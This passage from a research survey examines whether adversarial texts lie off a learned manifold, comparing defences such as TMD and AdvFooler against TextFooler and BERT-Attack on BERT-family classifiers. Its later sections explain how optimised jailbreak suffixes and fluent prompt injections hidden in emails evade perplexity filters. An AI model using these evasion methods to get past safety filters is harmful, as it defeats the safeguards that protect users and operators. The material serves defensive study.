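An input can leave the set of token embeddings only if someone changes the vectors directly. Some defences do this in training. FreeLB, for example, adds small adversarial perturbations to the word vectors, which then no longer correspond to any word. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), a benchmark of defences, found that FreeLB raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack on short film-review sentences only from 8.57% to 10.32%. A small ball around a word's vector probably contains few of the words an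 attacker would substitute. Results were better on longer texts. For news articles, a study by Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 36.8% to 49.9%.

### Projecting whole texts onto a learned manifold

BERT and similar models pass the token embeddings through many layers and produce one vector for the whole text, which a classifier uses. This vector depends on word order and context. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal states of three families of models have an intrinsic dimension of only about 15 to 22, in spaces of 768 to 2,048 dimensions. These figures are uncertain because *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) reports that such estimates depend on the model that produces the vectors.

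Nguyen and Luu (2022), in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, use this space for a projection defence like those for photographs. Their method, TMD, trains a generative network G on the vectors of ordinary texts. G takes a continuous code z and a discrete code c, which selects one of several separate pieces of the manifold. To project a text's vector t, TMD predicts its piece c_t, draws k random codes and keeps the one that comes closest:

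$$\hat t = G(z^*, c_t), \qquad z^* = \arg\min_{z\in\{z_1,\dots,z_k\}} \|G(z,c_t)-t\|_2$$

The classifier then receives t̂ instead of t. The table shows accuracy on unaltered texts and under two attacks, TextFooler and BERT-Attack. RoBERTa is a later version of BERT.

| Data | Model | No attack | No attack, TMD | TextFooler | TextFooler, TMD | BERT-Attack | BERT-Attack, TMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
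| AG News | BERT | 94.39% | 94.29% | 27.9% | 50.0% | 39.0% | 55.2% |
| AG News | RoBERTa | 95.04% | 95.03% | 34.5% | 54.0% | 44.5% | 56.7% |
| IMDB | BERT | 92.15% | 92.17% | 2.3% | 44.2% | 1.0% | 33.7% |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | 93.24% | 93.26% | 1.0% | 66.8% | 0.1% | 51.6% |
| Yelp | BERT | 95.28% | 95.24% | 10.5% | 40.9% | 2.8% | 28.6% |
| Yelp | RoBERTa | 96.64% | 96.62% | 20.1% | 70.9% | 9.0% | 51.0% |

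TMD caused almost no loss of accuracy and beat the other defences in most of the tests. It was essential that the generator's manifold consist of separate pieces. With a connected manifold, accuracy for BERT on IMDB under BERT-Attack dropped from 33.7% to 4.3%. Brown and colleagues likewise found that disconnected models suit images better.

Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, reran TMD and got similar figures, such as 45.1% for BERT on IMDB under TextFooler. Their results also give a reason to doubt that the manifold explains these figures, because their own defence, AdvFooler, reached 49.1% in the same test without modelling the manifold. AdvFooler adds random noise inside the network, so that an attacker who queries it gets misleading hints about which words matter. With RoBERTa, TMD was slightly ahead, at 66.4% to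 63.7%.

TMD's projection is also random if it draws new codes for each query, so part of its benefit may come from confusing the attacker in the same way. Nguyen and Luu also found, consistent with this, that drawing more than a certain number of codes made the defence slightly less robust, even though it brings t̂ closer to t. They suggest that the extra codes come from improbable regions off the true manifold.

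An adaptive attack could help settle the question, for instance by averaging out the randomness. Hoang and colleagues name this as an untested weakness of AdvFooler. Neither paper tries an adaptive attack on TMD, and none seems to have been published. The attacks in the table queried the defended model but used a search designed for undefended models.

### Do adversarial texts leave the manifold?

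Nguyen and Luu also measured the distance from t to t̂ for IMDB reviews. It was clearly larger for adversarial reviews than for clean ones in all three models they tested. When they instead replaced the same share of words with random synonyms, the distance was about the same as for clean reviews. They conclude that adversarial texts leave the manifold, and that word substitution alone doesn't cause this.

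The control does not quite match the attack. The control replaced words with synonyms, but BERT-Attack, which produced the adversarial reviews, replaces them with words that fit the context, and "bad" fits nearly everywhere that "good" does. A limit on overall sentence similarity rules out some of these replacements, but reversing a few adjectives in a 300-word review may not lower the similarity much.

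The attack also stops as soon as the label changes, so the reviews it produces probably lie just across the decision boundary. If positive and negative reviews form two separate clusters, a vector halfway between them is far from both. A real review that praises the acting and condemns the plot might also lie between them. Comparing adversarial reviews with real ones that the classifier labels with equally low confidence would show whether the attack itself adds to the distance.

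Some detectors also assume that adversarial texts lie off the manifold. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) hides words in the input and has a language model fill them in, which should bring an adversarial text back to the manifold. If the classifier's answer changes a lot, the detector flags the text. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023), which presents an earlier version of the method, also describes a different detector that assumes attacks favour words that were rare in the training data. For text, being "off the manifold" may often mean little more than containing such words.

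### Improbable strings and fluent ones

Text has one advantage over images and motions. A language model assigns every string a probability, so a defender can estimate directly how likely an input is. The usual measure is perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

where w₁ to wₙ are the tokens. If each token had a probability of 1/20 given the ones before it, the perplexity would be 20. For tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, it is in the tens of thousands or higher.

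Some attacks on chatbots that refuse harmful requests use an automatic search to find a string that makes the model comply when it is added to the request. Such strings often look like gibberish, and *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025) describes them as far outside the distribution of ordinary prompts. If each of a string's twenty tokens has a probability of 1/50,000 instead of 1/20, the whole text is about 10⁶⁸ times less probable, although the request hasn't changed.

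A filter can reject prompts whose perplexity is too high, but averaging over a long prompt may hide a short improbable string. In a prompt of 500 tokens, the twenty improbable ones above would raise the perplexity only from 20 to about 27. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) therefore also tests a filter that examines ten tokens at a time. An existing attack had trouble finding strings that were both effective and probable. However, a search designed for low perplexity could almost always pass the simple filter, though it passed the ten-token filter less reliably. The filters also flagged about one in ten harmless prompts.

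Fluent attacks can evade filters that flag improbable text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested one such filter, based on perplexity, on malicious instructions hidden in emails that Google's model retrieves. The filter worked extremely well against unreadable strings but poorly against instructions that a person could read. Code, web addresses and mathematics can cause false alarms because they also have high perplexity.

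### Which claims can be stated for text

For strings, a limit on the number of edits already guarantees that all adversarial examples lie close to the manifold, but this closeness is uninformative because a single edit can produce a text with a different true label. The other two claims make sense if "on the manifold" means "probable as real text". Optimised gibberish is then off the manifold, while "Skip the films" is plausibly on it. An attacker can search for either kind, so neither claim describes adversarial text in general.

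For single token embeddings, none of the claims says anything useful about an attacker who types text, since every token comes from the table.

All three claims have a meaning for the vectors of whole texts, where distances and directions exist. The best evidence there is for the claim that adversarial texts leave the manifold, with the reservations about Nguyen and Luu's control. The nearness assumption is open. If F(x) is the vector of a clean text x on the manifold M, and x' is the altered text, the inequality becomes

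$$\mathrm{dist}(F(x'),M) \le \|F(x')-F(x)\|_2$$

and a limit on the number of edits puts no useful limit on the right-hand side, because one word can move the vector a long way. Someone would have to measure that movement and compare it with the gap between classes. The result would also hold only for the model that computed the vectors, because another model puts the same texts in different places.
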